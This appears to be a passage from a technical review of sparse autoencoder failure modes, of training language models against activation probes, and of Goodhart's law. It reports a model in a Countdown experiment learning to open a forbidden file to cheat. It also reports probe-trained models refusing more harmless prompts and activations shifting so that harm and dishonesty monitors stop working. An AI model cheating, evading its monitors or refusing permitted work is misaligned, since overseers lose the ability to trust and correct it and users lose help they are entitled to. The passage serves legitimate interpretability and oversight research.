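The L1 penalty depends on how strong the active latents are as well as how many there are, so training can lower it by making them all weaker. Suppose a token's activations contain one concept with a strength of 2, and the correct latent is active with strength h. The loss is (2 − h)² + λh. With λ = 0.4, the correct strength gives a loss of 0.80, but a strength of 1.8 gives 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76 with the same number of active latents.

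This effect is called shrinkage. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces it to a property of L1 penalties that the statistician Robert Tibshirani described in 1996, and credits Wright and Sharkey with identifying it in sparse autoencoders in 2024. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024) points out that rescaling all the strengths does not necessarily correct it. In the example, a concept of strength 2 loses 10% of its strength, while one of strength 0.5 would lose 40%.

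*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) kept the latents that a trained autoencoder had selected for each input and recalculated only their strengths to minimise the reconstruction error. For an autoencoder trained with an L1 penalty, this closed 91% of the reconstruction gap and raised the strengths by nearly a quarter on average.

Two designs largely remove shrinkage:

- **Gated autoencoders** use one path to decide which latents are active and another to estimate their strengths, and only the first path has an L1 penalty. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), their reconstructions were about the right size, while those of ordinary autoencoders were too small, especially when λ was large. The cost is a more complicated encoder.
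- **TopK autoencoders** keep the k strongest latents for each token, set the others to zero and need no penalty. Recalculating their strengths left the average unchanged. The cost is that researchers have to choose k in advance, and every token gets the same number of latents. A variant called BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch.

Shrinkage is a fairly mild fault because the right latent still activates, but too weakly. The next problem affects which latents activate, and neither design prevents it.

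### Feature absorption

Some concepts imply others. The word "short" always starts with S, so a faithful dictionary with one latent for "short" and another for "starts with S" would activate both on that word. But the autoencoder can activate fewer latents by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and keeping the "starts with S" latent off for that word. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this feature absorption.

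The table compares the two dictionaries, assuming both concepts have strength 1 and perpendicular directions. The penalties have not been multiplied by λ.

| Text | Active latents, faithful | Penalty, faithful | Active latents, absorbed | Penalty, absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| "short" | 2 | 2.00 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 100 tokens with 15 like "sun" and 5 "short" | 25 | 25.00 | 20 | 22.07 |

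The penalty of 1.41 is √2, the length of the sum of the two directions. Both dictionaries reconstruct every token perfectly, so the absorbed one has the lower loss because its penalty is smaller. But someone using its first latent to find words starting with S would miss "short". The same kind of gap would be more serious in a latent used to detect deception or bias.

Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. If both concepts occur together with probability p and the general one occurs alone with probability q, the expected penalty is

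p(2 − δ) + q

which falls steadily as δ rises, while the reconstruction stays perfect. Their proof lets the direction of the specific latent grow longer, which exaggerates the saving. With the length fixed at 1, as in the table, the penalty still falls all the way to complete absorption.

They also found absorption in real autoencoders. In one trained on Gemma-2-2B, a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S was inactive on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as the main latent's, but it was active about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but didn't have much effect once they had taken the "starts with S" component out of it.

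Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds that Google DeepMind had released. It was more common with larger dictionaries and fewer active latents. The measured rates probably understate the true ones, because the test counts only cases where the main latent does not activate at all and a single other latent clearly replaces it.

TopK autoencoders also showed absorption, even though they have no L1 penalty. With a fixed number of latents per token, merging two concepts into one latent frees a latent for a third concept, which improves the reconstruction. Absorption therefore comes from using the number of active latents as a stand-in for interpretability.

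### Why more data does not help

A tight limit on L0, the number of latents active at a time, can make the correct dictionary worse at reconstruction than an incorrect one. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created artificial activations from 50 known concepts, with an average of 11 active at a time, and trained an autoencoder that could use only five latents at a time. Its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true concepts under the same limit. The trained latents mixed correlated concepts. If "hockey" often occurs with "Canada" but has no latent available, adding a little "hockey" to the "Canada" latent lowers the average error.

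When L0 is below the true number of active concepts, the correct dictionary is provably not a local minimum of the expected loss. In a small experiment with five concepts, training that started from the correct dictionary moved away from it when L0 was slightly too low.

Reward models can usually withstand more optimisation when they are trained on more data, but more data would not fix the sparsity penalty. The proofs for sparse autoencoders concern the expected loss over all possible data, so a larger sample would only make training find the wrong dictionary more reliably. The penalty also measures sparsity correctly, since the absorbed dictionary does use fewer latents. PESQ's loud click also worked regardless of the amount of data, but researchers could block it and still measure nearly the same thing. Absorption is harder to block because it exploits the property that the penalty rewards.

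These proofs assume simplified activations, such as perpendicular directions for the concepts. They show that some unfaithful dictionaries have a lower loss than the correct one, but not how far training on a real language model will move towards such dictionaries.

Raising L0 is only a partial remedy, because latents also became mixed when L0 was too high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the L0 at which the latents' directions overlap least. In their artificial data, this value was the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B, it coincided with the best detection of labelled concepts, and most commonly used autoencoders had a lower L0 than this method suggests.

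### Matryoshka autoencoders

The most successful fix for absorption changes the reconstruction task. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained nested dictionaries in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. The loss sums the reconstruction errors from using only the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The smallest dictionary has too few latents to give every word its own, so it needs general latents such as "starts with S". If that latent did not activate on "short", the small dictionary would reconstruct the word badly, and the loss would rise.

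The table compares this design with an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, both with an average of 40 active latents.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the reconstruction | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed to identify a first letter | 3 | 1 |

A developer who compared only sparsity and reconstruction would have chosen the BatchTopK autoencoder. The absorption rate is a fairly independent check because it was not part of the loss. However, it covers only first letters, and the researchers designed their method with absorption in mind.

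Reconstruction was slightly worse, and training took about 50% longer. The small inner dictionaries may also merge correlated concepts. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that the reconstruction loss causes this when an autoencoder has fewer latents than there are concepts, and that it gets worse as the dictionary gets smaller. They propose a modified Matryoshka design to reduce the merging. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nothing in the Matryoshka design ensures that separate training runs find the same latents.

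### Sparsity and reconstruction compared with usefulness

Karvonen and colleagues made the broadest comparison, scoring more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight measures. BatchTopK had the best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction below an L0 of 100, where Matryoshka came fifth of the seven. Yet Matryoshka did best on five of the eight measures at an L0 of 40 to 200. Increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved reconstruction, but it worsened absorption, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Gated autoencoders reconstructed better than a design called p-anneal but had more absorption.

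*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) recommends against using two of the five usefulness measures on which Matryoshka did best, because they are unreliable. On spurious correlation removal, a perfect autoencoder for artificial data scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. Scores on targeted probe perturbation fell as training progressed. The evidence for Matryoshka's advantage therefore comes from the other three measures: how well single latents detect labelled concepts, absorption, and RAVEL. RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering related facts.

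Artificial data gives clearer evidence because the true concepts are known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used 16,384 concepts, many of them arranged in hierarchies, and measured how accurately each latent detected its closest concept. Matryoshka autoencoders did best, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time to explain whatever remains of the activations, reconstructed them best but detected concepts poorly. When the concepts' directions overlapped more, matching pursuit's reconstruction improved, but its latents matched the true concepts less well. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached an F1 score of 0.974, so the activations contained much more information about the concepts than any autoencoder recovered.

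Autoencoders can also have the same sparsity and reconstruction scores but very different dictionaries. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four designs on artificial data with 3,200 concepts, some much more common than others. All four had a target L0 of 20, the true value, and explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU (which learns a threshold for each latent) and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones. Matryoshka did well on *SynthSAEBench*, but the concepts here were independent and had no hierarchy for its nested dictionaries to capture, so the two results don't conflict.

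Korznikov and colleagues used real activations to compare ordinary sparse autoencoders with ones whose latent directions had to stay close to random starting points. The restricted versions scored slightly lower on interpretability, which a language model judged (0.87 against 0.90), and on detecting labelled concepts (0.69 against 0.72). They scored slightly higher on the RAVEL benchmark (0.73 against 0.72).

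The restriction still let these latents learn a good deal. It required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, which allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a concept perpendicular to it. With completely fixed random directions, the RAVEL score dropped to about 0.6, but detection of labelled concepts matched ordinary training at one sparsity level. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a labelled concept by chance, so a good detection score is weak evidence that training found the model's own concepts.

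Researchers can also compare sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on the practical task of detecting concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) looked for difficult conditions in which classifiers built on latents might do better than ordinary ones. The latent-based classifiers seemed promising at first, but improved versions of the ordinary methods achieved the same results.

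## Probes of internal activations used as penalties

The ordinary classifiers that matched sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts are mostly probes, which read a concept directly from a model's activations. Developers use probes as monitors, for example to flag harmful requests, and some researchers now also train models on their scores. A linear probe gives an activation h the score

z = w · h + b

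where researchers fit the direction w and the offset b to labelled examples. With w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the activation (3, 1) scores 4 and (0, 2) scores −3. A positive score means that the probe detects the concept.

A developer who penalises a probe's score wants to change the model's behaviour, such as how often it gives harmful answers. Unlike the corridor penalty described earlier, which used output probabilities, a probe penalty uses activations, which can change while the output stays the same. The probe may also stop working as a monitor even if behaviour improves, so studies have to measure both the model's behaviour and whether the probe still works.

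### Two ways to lower a probe's score

Let s(y) be the probe's score for a text y, and p(y) the model's probability of writing that text. Training tries to lower the average score over the texts the model writes. The gradient of that average has two terms:

∇(average score) = average of [s(y) × ∇ log p(y)] + average of [∇ s(y)]

The first term changes which texts the model writes. The second changes the activations for a given text, and so its score.

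Suppose 60% of a model's answers are harmful, and a probe scores harmful answers 3 and harmless ones 1, for an average of 2.2. If training reduces the share of harmful answers to 10%, the average falls to 1.2. The average also falls to 1.2 if training instead shifts the activations so that every answer scores one point lower, even though 60% of the answers are still harmful.

Using the score only as a reward keeps the first term and drops the second. The second term is a gradient through the metric, as in the direct optimisation of self-certainty that ended in collapse. The activations can still drift as a side effect of training. To keep that drift from affecting the score, researchers can run the text through a frozen copy of the original model and apply the probe to the copy's activations.

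### Frozen and refitted probes

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, used the second term as their main training signal. The model wrote answers, and training lowered the probe's score on the activations for those answers. For each token the loss was

max(0, 1 + z)

which is zero once the score is −1 or lower. A KL penalty kept the model's behaviour on ordinary requests close to the original.

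The models trained in the harmfulness experiments were Mistral 7B Instruct, which never had much safety training, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusals had been removed. The probes were fitted to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. Some runs kept the probe frozen, while others refitted it to the model's current activations after every update, either continuing from its previous weights or starting from scratch. The experiments also included a group of 16 nonlinear probes, which flags a token if any of the 16 does.

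The table shows harmfulness on 40 prompts from ClearHarm, a set not used in training or to choose the checkpoint. A language model judged the answers on the StrongREJECT scale, where 0 means no useful harmful content and 1 is the worst score.

| Probe used in training | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Linear, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Linear, continuously refitted | 0.06 | 0.22 |
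| Linear, refitted from scratch | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 16 nonlinear, frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 16 nonlinear, continuously refitted | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 16 nonlinear, refitted from scratch | 0.05 | 0.22 |

With frozen probes, the loss fell to zero while the models still gave harmful answers. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had shifted together toward the harmless side of the probe's boundary. For example, suppose the probe flags scores above 0, and harmful answers average 2 while harmless ones average −2. Lowering every score by 3 gives averages of −1 and −5, so the probe flags neither group. The groups are still as far apart as before, so a new probe with a different threshold could separate them.

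Refitting the probe moves its boundary after each shift in the activations, so a shift lowers the loss only briefly. Refitting worked, plausibly because a lasting reduction in the loss then required larger changes to the activations, which also changed what the model wrote.

Libon and colleagues chose checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original model's average score on three general benchmarks, but some individual scores fell by more than 5%. With the continuously refitted linear probe, the instruction-following score fell from 0.45 to 0.39 for Mistral and from 0.58 to 0.51 for Llama.

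The models' harmfulness scores were low, but explicit refusals made up at most 1% of their responses to harmful prompts at the selected checkpoints. The models often reinterpreted the request, for instance by answering a question about weapons with a recipe, or produced text that looked compliant but was useless. Many responses, especially from Mistral, were repetitive or broken. The loss penalised harmful activations but did not specify what a good answer would be.

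The improvement was also easily undone. For the Llama version trained with 16 continuously refitted probes, further training on 400 harmless conversations raised the harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.83. After the same training, the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.12.

The results for honesty were better in that the answers remained coherent. Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B against refitted probes for dishonesty and tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise says it believes. Honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with a group of nonlinear probes and 0.75 with a group of linear ones, while general ability stayed similar. They chose the checkpoints by their scores on the same prompts, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated. With 100 prompts, each score has a standard error of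 about 0.05.

### What new probes could still detect

Libon and colleagues then fitted new linear probes to the trained models. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

| | Original model | Trained on one linear probe | Trained on 16 nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
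| Mistral, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

These figures are for continuously refitted probes, but new probes did about as well on the models trained against frozen probes. Training had not removed the concept in either case.

The dishonesty figures come from the dataset used to fit the probes. On MASK, the benchmark used to measure honesty, a new probe scored only 0.73 on the original model and 0.69 to 0.72 on the trained ones. Training lowered the score only slightly, but the probe would have been a poor lie detector on those prompts even before training.

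The main test also had the trained model read existing answers from a dataset rather than write its own. It shows that the model still distinguishes harmful text from harmless text. A deployed monitor would have to detect harm in the model's own answers, which had changed considerably.

### The same score as a loss and as a reward

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, compared training with and without gradients through the score. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in showing that internal signals are useful for training.

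In the first comparison, Qwen3.5-9B solved Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle from the confidence experiments. The prompt gave an interval containing the target number. A separate file held the exact number, but the instructions told the model not to open it. The model could succeed without opening the file, because the target was always the lowest number in the interval. Correct solutions earned a reward whether or not the model had opened the file.

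With ordinary GRPO training, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. Subtracting the probe's score from the reward nearly eliminated this cheating, and the honest success rate reached 96% to 98%. A penalty based on a random direction did not help.

The version that passed gradients through the score also stopped the cheating, but it damaged the probe. Fel and colleagues had the trained models read old transcripts that contained permitted and forbidden actions, then used the original probe to tell the two apart. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each kind, fell from 0.98 to 0.57 by update 150, close to the 0.50 expected by chance. In the other variants it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. A new linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case.

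Behaviour improved in Countdown even as the probe failed, whereas frozen probes did little to improve behaviour in the harmfulness experiments. The Countdown loss included both gradient terms, so the first could reduce cheating while the second changed the activations.

The improvement carried over to a chess task that the models had not seen in training, which had a similar forbidden file. The original model opened the file in 30% of games, the model trained with ordinary GRPO opened it in 99%, and the models trained with the penalty opened it in at most 0.4%. Models whose score came from a frozen copy had the highest rate of honest success, at 71%.

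### Harmfulness and refused safe prompts

Fel and colleagues also repeated the harmfulness experiments with the training data of Libon and colleagues. Their method computed a direction from the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless answers. A frozen copy of the original model read each answer, and the answer's score along this direction was used only as a reward. They compared this method with a continuously refitted linear probe whose loss passed gradients through the activations.

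| Model and training | Harmfulness (ClearHarm) | Safe prompts refused | New safe prompts refused | AUROC of original probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 0.73 | 2% | 9% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, probe loss | 0.21 | 2% | 9% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, frozen-copy reward | 0.01 | 20% | 33% | 0.84 |
| Llama, original | 0.72 | 2% | 11% | 0.87 |
| Llama, probe loss | 0.30 | 10% | 14% | 0.52 |
| Llama, frozen-copy reward | 0.03 | 14% | 19% | 0.85 |

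The reward reduced harmful answers much further and preserved the original probe, but it made the models refuse more harmless requests. The rule for choosing a checkpoint contributed to this, because it selected the least harmful checkpoint that answered at least 80% of one set of safe prompts. The chosen Mistral checkpoint answered exactly 80% of that set, but only 67% of the safe prompts not used in the selection.

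The comparison probably favours the reward. Fel and colleagues tried more combinations of settings for their own method, and most results come from a single run per setting. They also compared it with the single linear probe, not the group of 16 that had worked best for Libon and colleagues. Training with that group had given harmfulness scores of 0.01 and 0.05, with only 1% and 6% of safe prompts refused, though many answers to harmful prompts were broken text. The two studies' figures come from separate runs, so small differences between them mean little.

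The evidence that gradients damage the original probe is stronger. When Fel and colleagues used the same probe as a reward, its AUROC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86, compared with 0.87 in a control without any harmfulness penalty. When they used it as a loss, with gradients passing through the probe, its AUROC fell to 0.58 to 0.64 within 50 updates, whether they froze or refitted the probe. A new linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86.

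The activations must have changed in other ways besides a uniform shift, because lowering every score by the same amount would leave their order unchanged and so could not cause this fall in AUROC. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below harmless ones.

Freezing the copy of the model that computes the score protects the probe, but the model being trained can still exploit the reward through the text it writes. In longer runs, the models produced long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored low on harmfulness but were of little use.

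### How a concept can leave a probe's reach

Fel and colleagues used a simpler task to study what happens to a concept when its probe fails. An image classifier has to tell land birds from waterbirds, but in the training photographs land birds always appear on land and waterbirds always on water, so the classifier can learn to recognize the background instead of the bird. On test images with all four combinations of bird and background, a classifier trained in the ordinary way reached only 51.6% accuracy on its worst combination.

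Here they penalised the model's use of the background, not its presence in the activations. If v is the background direction and f is the classifier's output, the simplest version of the penalty is

average of (∇f · v)²

which is zero when moving an activation along v does not change the output. Several penalties of this kind raised accuracy on the worst combination to between 93% and 97.7%. Fel and colleagues observed three changes that could make the background unreadable to the original probe.

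With the direction v fixed throughout training, the model began to represent the background along a different direction, where the penalty had no effect. Recomputing v every 50 steps raised accuracy on the worst combination from about 85% to 95%.

Some versions of the penalty also multiply by the activation's position along v. Training can then lower the penalty by removing information about the background from the activations. With these versions, the activations for land and water merged in the final layer, and even a new nonlinear probe could not tell them apart. Losing this information does little harm in a bird classifier, but a language model that could no longer recognise harmful requests could not refuse them reliably.

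Information that a linear probe can no longer detect can remain in a nonlinear form. Fel and colleagues applied LEACE, a method that makes the average activations for two groups equal, at layer 9. The original linear probe then scored an AUROC of 0.44 and a new one 0.59, while a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Linear probes worked again within two layers. For example, land images could give the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and water images (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0) and no straight line separates them, but a nonlinear probe could use the product of the two numbers, which is 1 for land and −1 for water.

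To distinguish these cases, Fel and colleagues propose five levels of monitoring. Each level allows more of the original monitor to change.

| Level and monitor | New direction | Nonlinear encoding | Erased from the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original linear probe | Can fail | Fails | Fails |
| 2. New linear probe, same layer | Works | Fails | Fails |
| 3. New nonlinear probe, same layer | Works | Works | Fails |
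| 4. New probe, different layer | Can work | Can work | Can work |
| 5. Separate model that reads the input or output | Can work | Can work | Can work |

Success at level 5 shows only that the concept is visible in the input or output, not that anyone can still read it from the trained model's activations. The original probe can still work after the concept's direction changes. With the frozen-copy reward, the harmfulness direction in Mistral rotated by about 50 degrees, but the original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.84.

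Penalising use also largely prevented OLMo 3 7B from becoming more sycophantic, meaning more likely to give up a correct answer when a user objects. The model normally became more sycophantic during DPO, although a language-model judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training examples. Training with the penalty kept most of the other gains from DPO. The original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a new linear probe still separated the examples perfectly.

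### Whether refitting makes concepts harder to read

Refitting the probe makes training respond to each new version, which could eventually make a concept undetectable by linear probes. Fel and colleagues demonstrated this in a small artificial network by completely removing the direction that encoded an unwanted feature and repeating the removal as the network continued to train.

When removals of the linear encoding were 20 or more steps apart, the network rebuilt a linear encoding between them. When they were 10 or fewer steps apart, linear probes found almost nothing, but a nonlinear probe could still recover the feature almost perfectly. The network also still used the feature, since its accuracy was 80%, compared with at most 65% for a network without the feature.

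The language-model experiments show no such change so far, although Libon and colleagues refitted their probes after every update. In the longer runs by Fel and colleagues, a nonlinear probe improved on a new linear one by only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as in the control without a harmfulness penalty. The penalty may have been too weak to cause the change, since it only discouraged the concept, whereas the artificial experiment removed the concept's direction completely. The runs were also short, at most a few hundred updates.

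### Probes that fail without any pressure

Ordinary training can change activations enough to ruin a probe, so a probe's failure does not prove that training exploited it. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small language models on artificial stories and fitted probes to the models' activations. When training continued without using the probes, their accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 steps in all three runs.

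The activations still contained the information the probes had been reading. Dingeto ran the same texts through the old and new versions of each model and fitted an affine map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant, from one set of activations to the other. Fitting the map needed no labels, and it fully restored the probes' performance. A rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance. These were small models trained from scratch, whose activations may change more in 1,500 steps than those of a large finished model.

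In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested more realistic updates on models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning with LoRA and related methods lowered a probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and left it below 0.70 in about 14%. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, caused a drop of at least 0.05 in only about 2% of cases. A label-free map like Dingeto's repaired all 111 damaged cases on which Duan tried it.

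The damage also depended on the concept being probed. Probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of all updates tested, compared with only 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. These unsafe-request probes stayed fairly stable even when fine-tuning changed the model's refusal behaviour.

A matched run without the penalty is needed to tell whether a probe lost accuracy through exploitation or ordinary drift. Goodfire's harmfulness experiments included such a run, and the original probe still scored 0.87 after it, so ordinary drift does not explain the fall to 0.64 or lower with the penalty. In Countdown, the original probe also lost some accuracy when the score was used only as a reward, and part of that loss may be ordinary drift.

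### Training to keep a concept readable

A probe's loss can also help preserve a concept. Dingeto added small classifiers to the training of Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter language model, to keep information about recent words easy to read from the model's activations. For 64 chosen words, new probes then reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 when the model was trained without the classifiers.

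This objective could also be exploited. Most of the 512 words were absent from any given passage, so the added classifiers achieved a low loss by always predicting "absent". New probes could recover no more information from the activations than before. Giving the rare positive cases more weight fixed the problem. The benefit depended on continued training with the classifiers. When Dingeto removed them and trained the model further, the AUROC for one group of words fell from 0.98 to 0.83 within 250 steps.

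### The dispute over training on internal signals

Many safety researchers want to reserve interpretability for testing. If a developer trains only on a model's outputs, probes can provide a separate check on whether the model merely looks safe. If the developer also trains on the probes, that check is no longer separate, and a low score may mean either that the behaviour has gone or that the probe no longer detects it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued against this practice in a 2025 essay, "The most forbidden technique". The same concern applies to training on monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

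Critics also worry that if training on a probe seemed to solve a problem such as cheating on tests, a company might adopt the method without checking whether other monitors still worked. Continuously refitting the probe makes this worry more serious, because it improves the training signal but puts pressure on every linear probe for the concept, not just one.

Supporters of this research reply that all training optimises some imperfect proxy, and that only experiments can show which proxies are safe. Interpretability also includes many tools, so damage to one probe need not affect the rest. Some add that probes are not yet reliable enough to serve as a final test, so training on them would lose less than critics assume. If the task can be done honestly, training might also lead the model to do so when that is easier than changing the activations. In Countdown, for example, the model could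 work out the target without opening the file.

Libon and colleagues regard their results as evidence against a blanket ban, because new probes still worked after training. Fel and colleagues argue that a suitable monitor can detect each change they found, and that ordinary post-training already threatens monitoring in other ways. They acknowledge that other changes may exist and that nobody knows whether the results hold for the largest models or for longer training.

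The experiments show that training against one probe does not necessarily make a concept unreadable, which was the simplest version of the objection. They do less to address the concern about losing an independent test. Fitting a new probe requires labelled examples of the concept, which these researchers had because they chose the concept in advance. A developer looking for an unexpected problem would not have those examples, and might rely on an old probe without knowing that training had made it less reliable.

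## Why some metrics held up and others did not

People preferred images from generators trained on Fréchet distance with three encoders, but listeners rated speech from a model trained on PESQ below the untreated noisy recordings. In both cases, gradients passed through a frozen metric. Mathematical work on Goodhart's law explains part of the difference, and comparing the cases explains a little more.

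### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a metric and a goal:

- **Regressional:** selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors, as in the example of the 1,000 candidates.
- **Extremal:** optimisation reaches conditions in which nobody had checked the metric, as when autonomous cars block an on-ramp.
- **Causal:** an intervention changes the metric without changing the goal, as when a teacher alters pupils' test scores.
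- **Adversarial:** someone with different goals acts on the metric, as when people breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Any inexact metric produces the regressional effect, so some inflation is expected in all eight cases. The reversals require at least one of the other mechanisms, and often more than one applies. The loud click in the PESQ case is causal because it disturbs the level estimate without removing the noise, and it is also extremal because ordinary recordings don't start with such a click. None of the eight cases requires an adversary, though competition entrants who tune to a published ranking formula are close to being adversaries.

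Extremal failures have two causes. The metric may be a simplification that leaves out terms too small to notice in ordinary cases, in which case better data can improve it. Or the relationship between the metric and what it measures may change beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low above its design speed. The failures of reward models seem to come at least partly from the first cause, since more training data made the models harder to over-optimise.

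### Light and heavy tails

These categories describe a failure but don't predict when it will happen. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) connect the outcome to how often very large errors occur. They write the metric as M = G + error, where G is true quality, and assume at first that the error is independent of G.

The earlier example of selecting the best candidate used normally distributed errors, which have a light tail. The table shows the same example with errors from a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a heavy tail. Both error distributions have a variance of 0.25, so the correlation between M and G is 0.89 in each case.

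| Candidates | Winner's M, light tail | Winner's G, light tail | Winner's M, heavy tail | Winner's G, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 40 | 0.1 |

The two metrics are equally good with ten candidates, but with a million, the top scorer on the heavy-tailed metric is barely better than a random candidate, whose expected quality is 0. An error of 40 on that metric is about as likely as a true quality of 5, so the top scorer almost always has a huge error. This problem can't be detected from the overall correlation.

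El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results for several combinations of distributions.

| Quality | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Quality keeps rising, while the correlation among selected candidates slowly approaches zero |
| Bounded | Exponential | Quality levels off, and the correlation becomes zero |
| Bounded | Power law | Quality rises, then falls back to the average |
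| Power law | Power law, thinner tail | The correlation approaches one |
| Power law | Power law, thicker tail | The correlation becomes negative |

A power law is a heavy tail in which the probability of exceeding x shrinks only as a power of x. When errors follow a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation, may do harm. With a correlation of 0.9, this rule allows selecting roughly the top half. Selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule comes from their results for bounded quality and can be too strict elsewhere. In the example above, the rule would also allow only the top half, but quality kept rising until the selection was much stricter.

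Errors that are independent of quality cannot explain every failure. With such errors, a better candidate is at least as likely as a worse one to pass any score threshold, so the candidates that pass are on average at least as good as the rest. Selection may not improve expected quality, but it can't lower it. Training on BLEURT made the translations much worse, so either the metric's errors must have depended on quality or training must have produced kinds of output that the model did not produce before.

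When a metric's errors depend on quality, selecting on that metric can do unlimited damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which worse outputs have heavier-tailed errors, and stricter selection drives expected quality towards minus infinity. This happens even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that a thinner error tail can even be worse. In its example, quality is never negative, and the largest errors tend to fall on the worst outputs. Among outputs that score above a high threshold m, expected quality is roughly (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a thinner tail. With η = 1 and m = 10, expected quality is about 0.01 when b is 3 and 0.0001 when b is 5. The paper also shows that dependence between quality and error does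 little harm if the two are jointly normal and quality varies more than error. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing which outputs have the large errors as well as how heavy the tail is.

### When exploitation is impossible

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if it can never rise while true quality falls. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. If its reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans each room or doesn't. If the reward counts only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth twice as much.

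Even the two-room reward fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, so it scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time, so it is worth 1.9 but scores only 0.9, lower than the first robot.

This is an instance of their theorem that any useful proxy can be hacked when all randomised behaviours are available, unless it ranks every behaviour exactly as the true reward does. Restricting the model to behaviours that score close to the best on the proxy, or to nearly deterministic ones, does not help. With a finite list of behaviours, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, but a given metric may not be one. The finite case offers little protection for language models and image generators, because they produce random outputs and have continuously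 adjustable weights.

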